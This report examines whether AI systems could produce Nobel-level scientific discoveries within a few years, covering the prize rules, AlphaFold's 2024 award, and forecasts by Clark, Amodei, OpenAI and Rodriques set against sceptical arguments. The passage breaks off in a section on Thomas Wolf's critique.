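# AI-assisted scientific discovery and the prospect of Nobel-level results within a few years

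## What would count as a Nobel-level result from AI

AI-assisted scientific discovery is research in which artificial intelligence does part of the work, such as analysing data, proposing hypotheses or running experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces it back to DENDRAL, a program that a Stanford University team built in the 1960s and 1970s to infer the structure of molecules from chemical measurements. Many of today's systems use large language models, which developers train first to predict what comes next in large amounts of text, and then to follow instructions and solve problems. These systems now contribute to research in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology.

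Some AI developers expect a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize from AI within a few years. Other researchers think it is much further off, and some doubt that anything a machine does should be called "discovery by AI". They disagree partly because they mean different things by the same forecast. In this report, a Nobel-level result is a finding as significant as those that win Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry or medicine, whether or not it wins a prize.

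### The prizes and their rules

Alfred Nobel's 1895 will, reprinted in the Nobel Foundation's statutes, set up yearly prizes for people who have "conferred the greatest benefit to humankind". Three of the five prizes are for science. The physics prize is for "the most important discovery or invention", the chemistry prize for the most important "discovery or improvement", and the prize in physiology or medicine for the most important discovery. These differences matter for AI because a new method can be an invention or an improvement without being a new fact about nature.

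The other two parts go to literature and peace, and an economics prize in Nobel's memory dates from 1968. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, so an AI system could prove a very famous theorem and still not have a Nobel-level result in this sense. Mathematicians also settle their claims by proof rather than physical experiment, as King points out. A proof checker, a program such as Lean, can verify every logical step of a proof written in a formal language. That makes proving a stated theorem a verifiable task, meaning one whose answer people can check easily and reliably. A claim about a drug or a material usually has to be tested in a wet lab, where people or robots do physical experiments on chemicals, cells or organisms.

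The statutes also limit each prize to two works and three people. Work by someone who has since died is ineligible, although a laureate who dies before receiving the prize can still be awarded it. Nobel wanted to reward work from "the preceding year", but the statutes let the committees choose older work if its significance has only recently become apparent, so a prize can come decades after the discovery. Experience or expert scrutiny must have shown the work to be of "such outstanding importance as is manifestly intended by the will". If no work qualifies, the prize money is held over until the following year. In 2026 each prize was worth 12 million Swedish kronor, about $1.2 million, according to the Associated Press' *A list of this year’s Nobel Prize winners* (2026).

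Each prize-awarding body decides whether an institution can win its prize. In practice, only the peace prize has gone to organisations, and the science prizes go to individuals even when the project is very large. *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2026* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2026) cites one person, Francis Halzen, for "decisive contributions to" the IceCube Neutrino Observatory, a detector at the South Pole, and for the discovery of high-energy neutrinos from space.

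An AI system cannot currently win a Nobel Prize, because only living people, organisations and institutions are eligible, as Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* reported in October 2025. A prize for an AI system's discovery would therefore go to the people who built or used the system, or to nobody. In *AI could soon be making major scientific discoveries*, Cristianini notes that Nobel's will uses the word "person", but that the peace prize already goes to organisations. On that view, the obstacle is partly legal, because it depends on whether an AI system could ever have legal personhood.

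Nobody can apply for a Nobel Prize. The Nobel Foundation's *Statutes for the prizes awarded by the Royal Academy of Sciences* give the right to nominate in physics and chemistry to members of the Academy and its Nobel committees, earlier laureates, Nordic professors of physics and chemistry, holders of similar chairs at six or more universities that the Academy selects, and other scientists whom it invites. A committee of five then studies the proposals, and the Academy votes. The Academy keeps its files closed for at least 50 years, so if a committee ever weighs a machine's share of a discovery against a person's, outsiders will not learn its reasoning until then. The closest thing to a public account of the standard comes from Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the chemistry committee, who told Scientific American that a Nobel discovery must be useful, have a rich impact and open a door to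 further scientific understanding.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"AI will make a Nobel-winning discovery" can mean any of the following.

1. AI assists in prize-worthy work. People make the finding, and an AI system does part of the labour. This is an AI-assisted discovery.
2. AI leads prize-worthy work. The decisive idea or observation comes from an AI system, while people set the task, run the experiments or check the result. This is an AI-led discovery.
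3. AI does prize-worthy work autonomously. The system chooses the question, plans the work, interprets the results and revises its hypotheses without human intervention. This is an autonomous discovery.
4. A committee awards a prize for the work.

A Nobel committee has already awarded a prize for work with AI at its centre. Part of the 2024 chemistry prize went to the makers of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

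Autonomous discovery at Nobel level has not happened. Even King, who has spent two decades building robot scientists, described it in 2026 as still to come. Whether AI has led a discovery at that level is contested, because the answer depends on which idea one considers decisive, and AlphaFold may or may not count as a result. No science prize has yet been awarded on the ground that an AI system made the discovery. The 2026 awards went to a method for switching nerve cells on and off with light, the IceCube neutrino work, and chemical reactions in which some molecules outcompete others. Shoba (2026) reports in *The 2026 science Nobels went to decades-old discoveries* that all of this work began long before current AI systems existed.

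A Nobel Prize is a poor measure of what AI can do in a given year. An AI system might lead a Nobel-level discovery tomorrow, but the prize might come twenty years later, or never, if four people have equal claims or the key person dies first. A bet on the forecast should therefore specify whether the discovery or the prize would settle it.

### AlphaFold and the 2024 prizes

Proteins do most of the chemical work in living cells. Each is a string of amino acids, of which there are generally 20 kinds, folded into a three-dimensional shape that gives the protein its function. In 1961 the American scientist Christian Anfinsen concluded that the sequence of amino acids alone determines the shape. If so, a chemist should be able to work out the shape from the sequence, but Cyrus Levinthal calculated in 1969 that a protein of only 100 amino acids could in theory take at least 10⁴⁷ shapes. For half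 a century the dependable way to find the right one was to measure it, usually by X-ray crystallography, which could take years for a single protein. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They have revealed proteins’ secrets through computing and artificial intelligence* (2024) puts the number of proteins researchers had imaged by such methods at around 200,000.

AlphaFold2, the version that Google DeepMind entered in the 2020 test, takes a protein's amino acid sequence and searches databases for similar ones, often from other species. It lines them up and looks for positions that have changed together during evolution. If one amino acid acquires a charge and another far along the sequence acquires the opposite charge, the two probably attract each other and sit side by side in the folded protein. The system uses many such clues to map the estimated distances between amino acids. A neural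 network then refines the map and the alignment together, builds a three-dimensional structure, and feeds that structure back in for another round. After three rounds, it outputs the final structure and an estimate of how reliable each part is.

The test was CASP, the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction, which researchers have held every two years since 1994. They set it up because some teams had reported successes on proteins whose structure they already knew. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to assess the 2020 round, describe the safeguards in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021). The organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public. Teams submit predictions, and assessors compare them with the measured structures without knowing which team made each prediction.

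The main score is the percentage of positions in the predicted structure that fall within a set distance of their true positions when the two structures are overlaid, averaged over cutoffs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.) A score near 20 is close to random, one near 50 means the overall shape is right, and one above 95 means the model is as accurate as one built from experimental data. On the hardest proteins, the best scores had risen from about 40 to just over 60 in 2018, when the first AlphaFold took part. In 2020 AlphaFold2 had a median score of 92.4 across all its targets. On the hardest ones it usually scored above 80, while the runners-up stayed below 60. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports the same result as a distance. AlphaFold2's median error along the protein's backbone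 was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

The scores were so good that one assessor said the unknown team had either come close to solving the problem or cheated. Lupas and colleagues could test this with a protein from a microbe's membrane. Their laboratory had held X-ray data on it for almost a decade without managing to determine its structure, so nobody could have leaked the answer. Starting from AlphaFold2's prediction, they solved the structure readily. A better check would be hard to design after the fact, and this one is a useful standard for later claims.

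AlphaFold2 predicted a protein's static shape but not the path by which it folds, how it moves, or what it binds to, which is why Lupas and colleagues called it a first step. Even so, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They cracked the code for proteins’ amazing structures* (2024) credits it with predicted structures for virtually all of the 200 million proteins that researchers had identified, and with more than two million users. Manyika (2026), in *Introductory Notes*, gives a later figure of more than 3.3 million users. Manyika is a senior executive at Google, which owns the system, but acknowledges that announcements of AI advances in science have included overstatement and outright failures.

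Half of the chemistry prize went to David Baker of the University of Washington for designing new proteins by computer. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind, two of the AlphaFold paper's 34 authors, shared the other half "for protein structure prediction". The Academy's explanation of their award focuses on what people did. Hassabis took a team that had built game-playing programs and had it work on proteins. The first AlphaFold won a prediction competition in 2018, but progress then stalled. Jumper, who had simulated proteins during a doctorate in theoretical physics, had ideas for rebuilding it, and he and Hassabis led the redesign. People had chosen the problem, and others had spent decades measuring the structures from which the system learned.

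King concludes that prediction alone is not scientific autonomy. A predictive model usually starts with a problem defined by people, data they have selected and an external measure of success. Choosing which question to ask is an open-ended task with no automatic check of success, and in this case people did it. There is still some case for crediting the machine. Lupas and colleagues wondered whether protein structure had been too hard for the human mind to solve, and suspected that AlphaFold2 did well partly because its training removed human bias. Hassabis, Jumper and their colleagues made the discovery if it is the method, but a machine made it if it is the 200 million structures, which no person could have produced. The wording of the award fits the first reading better, and that reading is easier to defend because the team's ideas turned a stalled program into a working one.

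The 2024 physics prize is even further from a discovery by AI, because it went to people for inventing AI methods, from the 1980s onward. John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton received it for "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". A neural network is a set of nodes that hold values and influence each other through connections, and training makes some connections stronger and others weaker. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024) explains both contributions. Hopfield used the physics of magnetic materials to build a network that stores patterns as low-energy states. Given a damaged image, the network adjusts its nodes step by step to lower the energy until it settles on the most similar stored image. Hinton built on this with the Boltzmann machine, which learns from examples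 to recognise the characteristic features of a kind of data.

### The Nobel Turing Challenge

In 2016 Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist and the chief executive of Sony AI, set researchers the Nobel Turing Challenge, which is to build an AI system by 2050 that makes discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. The system must work "fully or highly autonomously" and at a level comparable to the best human scientists, a harder goal than anything the 2024 prizes recognised. Yolanda Gil, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, told Scientific American that such a system would have to oversee the process from beginning to end, deciding which questions to answer, which experiments to run and which data to analyse.

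By that standard AlphaFold does not qualify, however important its output. The word "highly" does allow some human involvement. A system that did everything except choose its field, or that had a technician to load the samples, might satisfy the organisers, although strictly autonomous discovery would involve no human intervention. King, one of the organisers, now thinks progress is ahead of schedule.

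### Assistants, agents, laboratories and scientists

King sorts scientific AI into four classes, according to how much of the research a system carries out. They overlap at the edges.

| Class | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI scientific assistant | Helps with particular activities, such as literature search, data analysis or prediction, under close human direction | A program that reads and summarises papers |
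| Agentic scientific system | Plans and carries out research of many steps on a computer, and need not touch the physical world | The AI Scientist, a 2024 program that goes from an idea to a written paper |
| Self-driving laboratory | Selects, runs and analyses physical experiments in a closed loop, within a defined domain | Eve, a robot for early drug discovery |
| AI scientist | Forms hypotheses, designs and carries out experiments, interprets the results and revises its hypotheses, with a stated degree of autonomy | Adam, a robot for yeast genetics |

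Despite its name, The AI Scientist is an agentic system in King's scheme. King warns that a language model that writes a research paper is not necessarily an AI scientist. Similarly, a laboratory with a robot arm is self-driving only if its software uses the results of one experiment to choose the next.

Adam was the first machine to run the whole cycle on a real problem, finding out what particular genes do in baker's yeast. King's group built it and described it in papers published in 2004 and 2009. Adam stored its background knowledge of yeast biology and a set of competing hypotheses as statements in formal logic, then looked for experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses. If one hypothesis assigned a certain job to gene A and another assigned it to gene B, the useful experiment was one for which they predicted different outcomes. Adam's robotics carried out the experiment,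 its software interpreted the measurements, and it raised or lowered the probability of each hypothesis before choosing the next experiment. The findings were modest but new, and they came from this cycle, though people had picked the organism and the kind of question.

Eve followed in 2015, with less emphasis on explicit hypotheses. It screened chemical compounds as possible drugs, learned from each batch which ones looked promising, and tested those next. King treats Adam as the ancestor of AI scientists and Eve as the ancestor of self-driving laboratories. He is describing his own group's work, though the designs of both systems are published.

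### How a language-model agent does research

Adam used logic that people had written for one small area of biology. Most recent systems use a large language model, which is far more general. On its own, such a model only produces text, one token at a time. A token is the unit developers use to measure how much a model reads and writes, and it is about three quarters of an English word. An agent is a language model that plans and carries out many steps using tools such as search engines, code and databases.

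The model receives a goal written by a person and a description of the tools it can use. It writes a plan and then a request, such as to search for papers on an enzyme or to run code on a table of measurements. An ordinary program carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. If the code failed, the model reads the error message and writes a corrected version. If the analysis turned up something odd, it may change the plan. This process repeats until the model writes up its findings or the time or money runs out.

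Developers often divide the work among several copies of a model: one plans, another searches the literature, another writes code and another criticises. Co-Scientist's agents, for example, propose, debate and rank biomedical hypotheses, and refine the better ones. An agent can also run wet-lab experiments if one of its tools is a lab machine. Gabe Gomes and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built a separate system, Coscientist, that plans chemical reactions and carries them out on robotic equipment.

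James Zou of Stanford University described one AI system's result to Scientific American. His group gave its system a published paper and the accompanying genetic data. The system reported that certain kinds of dying immune cells swell more often in COVID-19 patients, a possibility the paper had not examined. Running the statistics behind such a report is close to a verifiable task, since another program can repeat them, but deciding whether the swelling matters and what to do about it is open-ended.

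Someone also has to establish priority, meaning that nobody had found the result before. A model trained on much of the scientific literature can restate an old result in new words. It can also combine published findings in a new way, which is a recognised route to discovery that predates language models. In 1986, Don Swanson linked research on fish oil and blood viscosity with research on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. The evidence had all been published, but no publication had directly connected fish oil with the disease.

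## The case for prize-worthy AI discoveries within a few years

Most of the people who expect AI to soon produce a Nobel-level result build AI for a living. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei are co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Amodei is its chief executive. Clark (2026) gave the most precise date in a lecture at Oxford that May, published in *Import AI 458*. Amodei argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024 that AI could fit decades of progress in biology into a few years. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, was more cautious in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025). Sam Rodriques, who runs FutureHouse, a San Francisco research lab, gave his prediction to Scientific American. King, at Cambridge, is the only university researcher in the group.

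| Who | Said in | What they expect | By when | AI's part in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | May 2026 | A discovery that later wins a Nobel Prize | April 2027 | Works in a team with people |
| Amodei | October 2024 | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology | 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives | Does or directs nearly everything biologists do |
| OpenAI | November 2025 | "Very small discoveries", then "more significant" ones | 2026, then 2028 and beyond | Works alone or makes people more effective |
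| Rodriques | October 2025 | A discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize | 2030 "at the latest" | Needs no human |
| King | October 2025 and 2026 | AI systems good enough to win Nobel Prizes | In 10 to 50 years, with progress "ahead of schedule" for 2050 | Works fully or highly autonomously |

### What each prediction commits its author to

Clark's published text predicts that in April 2027 people and an AI system will make a discovery that "will subsequently get a Nobel Prize". *Notes from Jack Clark's Lecture at Oxford*, written by an audience member, instead has a joint team winning the prize itself that month, which cannot happen because the committees announce the prizes in October. The published version is the one to judge Clark by, and it requires less of the AI system than people may assume. An AI-assisted discovery would probably satisfy it, as long as the system did enough to count as part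 of the team. The prediction will be hard to score when its deadline passes, because the prize could come at any later date. In May 2027, the best anyone could do is ask experts whether a recent finding looks good enough to win.

Clark went further in an October 2026 lecture at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Bangkok, telling economists and officials that "the singularity is here" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). He meant a period in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. He described the evidence more cautiously, saying the year had brought the "first signs" that AI systems may be capable of science at the frontier.

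Amodei's forecast depends on when "powerful AI" arrives. He defined this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can direct laboratory robots or people. In 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that it might arrive within one to two years (Fortune, 2026). If it arrives in 2027, his "compressed 21st century" of biology would be complete between 2032 and 2037.

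Amodei's essay discusses the kind of discoveries that win Nobel Prizes, though it does not predict any prizes. He estimated that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. His examples include CRISPR gene editing, mRNA vaccines and optogenetics, which controls nerve cells with light. CRISPR won a Nobel Prize in 2020, mRNA vaccines in 2023 and optogenetics in 2026. He thinks powerful AI could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold, which would mean about ten Nobel-level results a year in biology alone.

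Rodriques made the most demanding dated prediction. He describes three stages of AI in science. Today's systems mostly assist with set tasks. The next ones will develop and test their own hypotheses by searching papers and data, and the last will generate their own questions and run their own experiments without people. He considers that last stage, autonomous discovery, inevitable, and his 2030 date seems to refer to it. He told Scientific American that the most likely fields are materials science and the treatment of diseases such as Parkinson's and Alzheimer's.

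King's dates are later than those of the optimists he is often grouped with. In October 2025 he called Nobel-winning AI "almost certain" and said the question was whether it would take 50 years or 10. A discovery in 2040 would be "ahead of schedule" for a 2050 goal, but few people would call that a few years away.

### OpenAI's forecast against what 2026 brought

OpenAI's forecast is the only one to have reached its first deadline. In November 2025 the company expected AI in 2026 to be "capable of making very small discoveries". It was "pretty confident" that systems in 2028 and beyond could make more significant ones, but added that it could be wrong. Neither statement mentions a Nobel Prize. Kevin Weil, the head of OpenAI's science team, expected 2026 to do for science what 2025 had done for software engineering, according to The Decoder.

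AI progress in mathematics far exceeded the forecast. By October, Clark could list AI contributions to solving the Navier–Stokes problem (one of the seven Millennium Prize problems), the Jacobian conjecture, and several problems posed by Paul Erdős. In many of these cases, the core insight came from an AI system.

AI made less progress in the natural sciences. Clark's examples from biology were viruses that researchers had designed from scratch with AI, new drug candidates for testing, and drugs already in trials that AI had largely designed. These results are useful, and some may prove important, but nobody can yet say how important. OpenAI's prediction of "very small" discoveries may have been about right for fields that depend on experiments, though it was too modest for those where a proof is enough to establish a result.

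### The argument in five premises

None of these people sets out the whole argument in one place, but their reasons fit together like this:

1. The abilities of AI systems are rising fast, and will probably keep rising.
2. Once one system can do research, its developer can run thousands of copies in parallel.
3. Every copy can draw on all fields of science, which no person can do.
4. Many discoveries lie unnoticed in data and papers that already exist.
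5. AI speeds up the making of better AI, so abilities will rise faster still.

If all five premises are true, a Nobel-level result within a few years looks likely. The first four could support that conclusion on their own, and the fifth mostly brings the date forward.

### Rising abilities

Clark starts with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on more than 40 tests. Scores have risen fairly predictably as developers have used more computing power and data. Companies are now spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing facilities, so he regards some further progress as already assured. OpenAI described the same trend in terms of task length, saying that within a few years AI went from doing software tasks that take a person a few seconds to ones that take more than an hour, while the cost of a given level of ability fell roughly 40-fold each year.

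AI models have recently scored very high on science problems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) describes TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 previously unpublished problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, working as an agent with research and computing tools, got 49 of the final answers right at an average cost of under $3 a problem. In several cases, the experts who had set the problems changed their own answers after reviewing disagreements with the models. The researchers behind the test nevertheless warn that AI agents have not yet led new advances in theoretical physics. Much of the work of discovery is finding a problem and stating it clearly enough to have an answer, which people had already done for all 50.

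King gives two reasons to expect the abilities to carry over to science. A scientific problem is narrow, so a system can work on it without understanding politics or family life. Nature is also "honest", meaning that experiments may be noisy but the physical world does not try to deceive the person studying it, as a business rival or an enemy might. Both points are reasonable, but they help more once somebody has chosen the problem. King says that people are still better at identifying which questions are important and which are merely tractable.

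### Thousands of copies

Training a human scientist takes decades and produces one scientist. "There is one of me," Clark told the IMF audience, adding that it had taken him almost 40 years to gain the experience to give the speech. An AI model is expensive to train but comparatively cheap to copy. Amodei expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work on unrelated problems or collaborate, perhaps after extra training in different specialities.

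*从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (字母榜, 2026), a Chinese profile of Clark, reports the lecture's figures of about ten million researchers in the world today and perhaps a billion virtual ones in the future. Each human scientist would lead hundreds or thousands of AI helpers.

The argument is that enough attempts can make a discovery likely even if the model gets no smarter. Suppose that one attempt at a hard problem has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the decisive idea. A thousand independent attempts would then have about a 10% chance of producing it at least once, and 10,000 would have about a 63% chance. (For *N* attempts that each have chance *p*, the formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.)

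The weak assumption in that calculation is that the attempts are independent. Copies of one model have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, so the ten-thousandth attempt may repeat the first. Someone also has to recognise the one good idea among 9,999 bad ones. In mathematics a proof checker can often do that, but in biology it may take 10,000 experiments.

Copies also help less when discoveries depend on each other. If a tool has to exist before anyone can make the observation that leads to the next tool, even a million researchers have to wait for it. Amodei calls this serial dependence, and it is one of his reasons for predicting a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one. But he believes most major discoveries in biology are independent enough for people to pursue many at once.

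The published examples are still small. In an Anthropic experiment that Clark described, one person ran a team of nine AI agents, setting some of the initial directions while the agents researched a question in AI safety. Clark expects this to become normal, but nine agents on a computer fall far short of thousands sharing a laboratory.

### Discoveries that nobody has noticed

A model that has read papers from every field might find connections that specialists miss. Swanson's 1986 link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome showed that such connections exist, and King thinks many more are hidden because no person can read all the relevant papers. Grace Huynh of the Allen Institute, a non-profit that maps the brain and its cells, told Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* that biologists now produce so much data that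 no single researcher can see every connection in it.

Amodei thinks that scientists who were smarter or better at making connections could make "hundreds" of major discoveries, and he gives three kinds of evidence. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many successful projects were cheap or looked unpromising, which suggests that ingenuity matters more than money. And some discoveries could have come much sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

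The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks because part of the delay was spent finding out what CRISPR does. Experiments did not show that it protects bacteria from viruses until 2007, so even a very clever reader in 1990 would not have had the facts. Examples like this are also chosen in hindsight, which leaves out the promising connections that led nowhere. The premise is probably true in a weaker form: existing data contain unnoticed findings, as Zou's COVID-19 result suggests, but nobody knows how many are at Nobel level.

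AI could also help in a more modest way, by choosing which experiments to run. Jonah Cool, who runs Anthropic's life sciences partnerships, described to Goldman a scientist with 100 experiments to do and money for ten. An AI system that picks the right ten would make a discovery more likely, even if every idea came from a person. That could be enough to fulfill Clark's prediction, though not Rodriques's.

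### Does AI speed up the making of better AI?

If AI systems can do AI research, each generation can help build the next one sooner. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. If it happens, forecasts that extend the past trend in a straight line would be too low. Clark expects AI systems to design their own successors without help by December 2028. OpenAI is aiming to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

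Anthropic and OpenAI have both described how AI is changing their own research.

By May 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. When Clark returned from leave in late February, he found that some colleagues no longer wrote any code themselves. They gave tasks to a new model, Opus 4.6, and spent their time managing its work and checking the results. He compares the effect to hiring many more employees and says it has sped up the company's development overall. This is his impression, not a measurement, and more code does not necessarily mean better models. Anthropic also has to put more effort into tools for testing what Claude writes.

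OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reports that the success rates of OpenAI's agents generally rose on both shorter and longer tasks between January and July. Another AI system judged the outcomes.

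People still do much of the work. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, though they also had much more computing power. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not grow as fast as these measures.

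The company calls its measurements preliminary. It also expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects those tasks, along with computing power, to become important limits on progress.

Speeding up one part of a job speeds up the whole job by less, and how much less depends on the share of time that part took. Clark says that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. Suppose that writing code used to take half of their time, and that they now do it ten times faster. The whole job would then take 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so research would go about 1.8 times as fast. If coding had taken only a tenth of their time, research would speed up by about 10%, which would be hard to see on any index.

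AI has probably begun to speed up AI research, though these figures don't show by how much, and people still seem to decide what to work on. How much this helps the forecast depends on the deadline. If AI doubled the pace of progress at every developer, the five months from December 2026 to the end of April 2027 would bring ten months' progress at the old pace, so Clark's prediction would still depend mainly on what models can already do. The effect is much larger for Rodriques, since the four years to the end of 2030 would bring eight years' progress. Amodei also expected AI to help build better AI, but guessed that the effect would be smaller than many people imagine, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

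### The commercial interest behind the forecasts

Most of these forecasters stand to gain if people believe them. When Clark spoke to the IMF meeting, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a reported valuation of around $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. 字母榜 puts Clark's fortune at $15.5 billion. Anthropic also wants laboratories as customers and partners, and FutureHouse exists to build the kind of system that Rodriques predicts. Amodei was aware of the problem in 2024, when he explained that Anthropic had said little about the benefits of AI partly because companies that do so can sound like propagandists.

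The interest has led to at least one embarrassing mistake. The Decoder reported that OpenAI executives had to delete posts falsely claiming that GPT-5 had solved open mathematics problems. Weil later described the model more modestly, as a sparring partner for researchers.

The companies' interest in these forecasts is a good reason to check what they say, but it does not show that the forecasts are wrong, since people can also profit from predictions that come true. The companies also know things that outsiders do not, because they work with unreleased models, and not all their statements have served their interest. OpenAI stood to gain from raising expectations for 2026, yet it predicted less than was achieved in mathematics that year. In September 2026 it also cautioned against reading too much into its own figures on agents. Claims are better judged by whether others can examine the evidence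 for them. Outsiders can examine the mathematical proofs, but they can only partly check OpenAI's figures on agents, because the company explained its methods but the data are internal. Clark's date of April 2027 rests on his own judgement of the trend, and he gave no calculation for it.

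## The case that such discoveries are further off

Many researchers who think AI is a long way from Nobel-level results accept that it is improving quickly, but doubt that the improvement extends to the parts of research that discoveries depend on most, such as finding a question worth asking or noticing that an accepted idea is wrong. Two older arguments for a longer timeline are that Nobel-level results are extremely rare and that forecasters have often predicted AI advances decades too early.

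### Tasks that are easy to check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the computer scientists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving fast, but they think the speed of its effects will be determined by how fast people and organisations change. They contrast this view with "technological determinism", the belief that superintelligent machines will overcome every such obstacle, and link to Amodei's compressed century as an example. The label fits Amodei imperfectly, since he also listed things that more intelligence cannot speed up. Kapoor and his colleagues note that AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, and they want researchers to work on making the trials faster.

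Most of this concerns AI's effects on society, so it bears more on when a prize might follow than on when a discovery might happen. A system could find the cause of Alzheimer's disease years before any patient benefits. Their claim of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones matters more for the forecast.

The way developers train models gives a reason to expect them to be better at proofs and code than at choosing research directions. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the reasoning behind the correct answers more likely. A program can quickly check a formal proof or test code, but finding out whether a new research direction was a good choice can take years, so this method provides little feedback on such choices.

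Two tests, neither of which needed a wet lab, provide some evidence for the gap. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had found that the length of task the best models could complete was doubling every four months. But when it asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that agents could do all the engineering on two unpublished research questions but wrote papers that the original researchers rejected.

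Benchmarks may also overstate how well AI does ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI can complete with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task length was 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's.

Todd (2026) replies in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that AI can be worse at a task and still be improving at it. Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check, partly because skills learned on checkable tasks carry over. If so, AI might be as good at open-ended research in 2028 as it was at mathematics in 2026. That would be too late for Clark's deadline of April 2027 but in time for Rodriques's 2030. However, Todd concedes that "research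 taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, may be improving more slowly than most skills. This matters because a scientist needs taste more than almost anything else to make a major discovery.

Narayanan makes a separate argument that would hold even if the gap closed. He thinks AI can take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving people the essential but hard-to-formalise work between tasks. He cites software as a precedent, because many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained. In science, he adds, individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures. If everyone uses similar models, their ideas may also become more alike.

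Narayanan's argument works well against Amodei's forecast, which is about the pace of a whole field. It is weaker against a forecast of one Nobel-level result, because a single team could make an exceptional discovery even in a decade when science as a whole progressed slowly.

### From single tasks to whole projects

Several researchers in the 2025 *Nature* feature that Scientific American reprinted doubted that AI would soon work autonomously. Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI helped test 57 AI agents. The agents completed specific scientific tasks about 70% of the time. When they had to come up with an idea, plan and run an experiment, analyse the data and write a full report, they succeeded only 1% of the time.

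Small failures compound quickly over a long project. An agent that got each of 13 steps right 70% of the time would complete all of them about 1% of the time (0.7¹³ ≈ 0.01). The same arithmetic also gives grounds for optimism, because at 95% per step the agent would finish about half of its projects. A moderate improvement on single tasks could therefore turn an almost useless autonomous researcher into a fairly good one. Downey's figures are more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since then. But the calculation assumes that every step can improve in the same way, which may not be true of choosing the idea.

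Other doubts in the feature were about AI's understanding. In one study, an AI model learned to predict how a planet orbits a star but could not reproduce the laws of physics behind the orbit. Another system learned to find its way around New York City but could not draw an accurate map of the streets. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thinks that people work out basic principles partly through living in the world, which AI knows only through data. He agrees that AI can speed up science, but thinks it is hype to suggest that a machine could make a Nobel-worthy discovery without human scientists.

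Yolanda Gil thinks an AI scientist would need to evaluate and adjust its own reasoning so that it could weigh up experiments and revise its theories based on the results. She expects Nobel-worthy discoveries to remain distant if language models continue to crowd out other kinds of AI research. But she thinks a large investment in basic research would bring them sooner.

### Good students and revolutionaries

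Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, replied to Amodei in 2025 with *The Einstein AI model*. He predicted that we would get "yes-men on servers" instead of a data centre full of Einsteins, and based this partly on his own experience. He had always been a top student, good at guessing what his teachers would ask, but was shocked to find during his doctorate that he was a mediocre researcher who struggled to challenge what he had learned.

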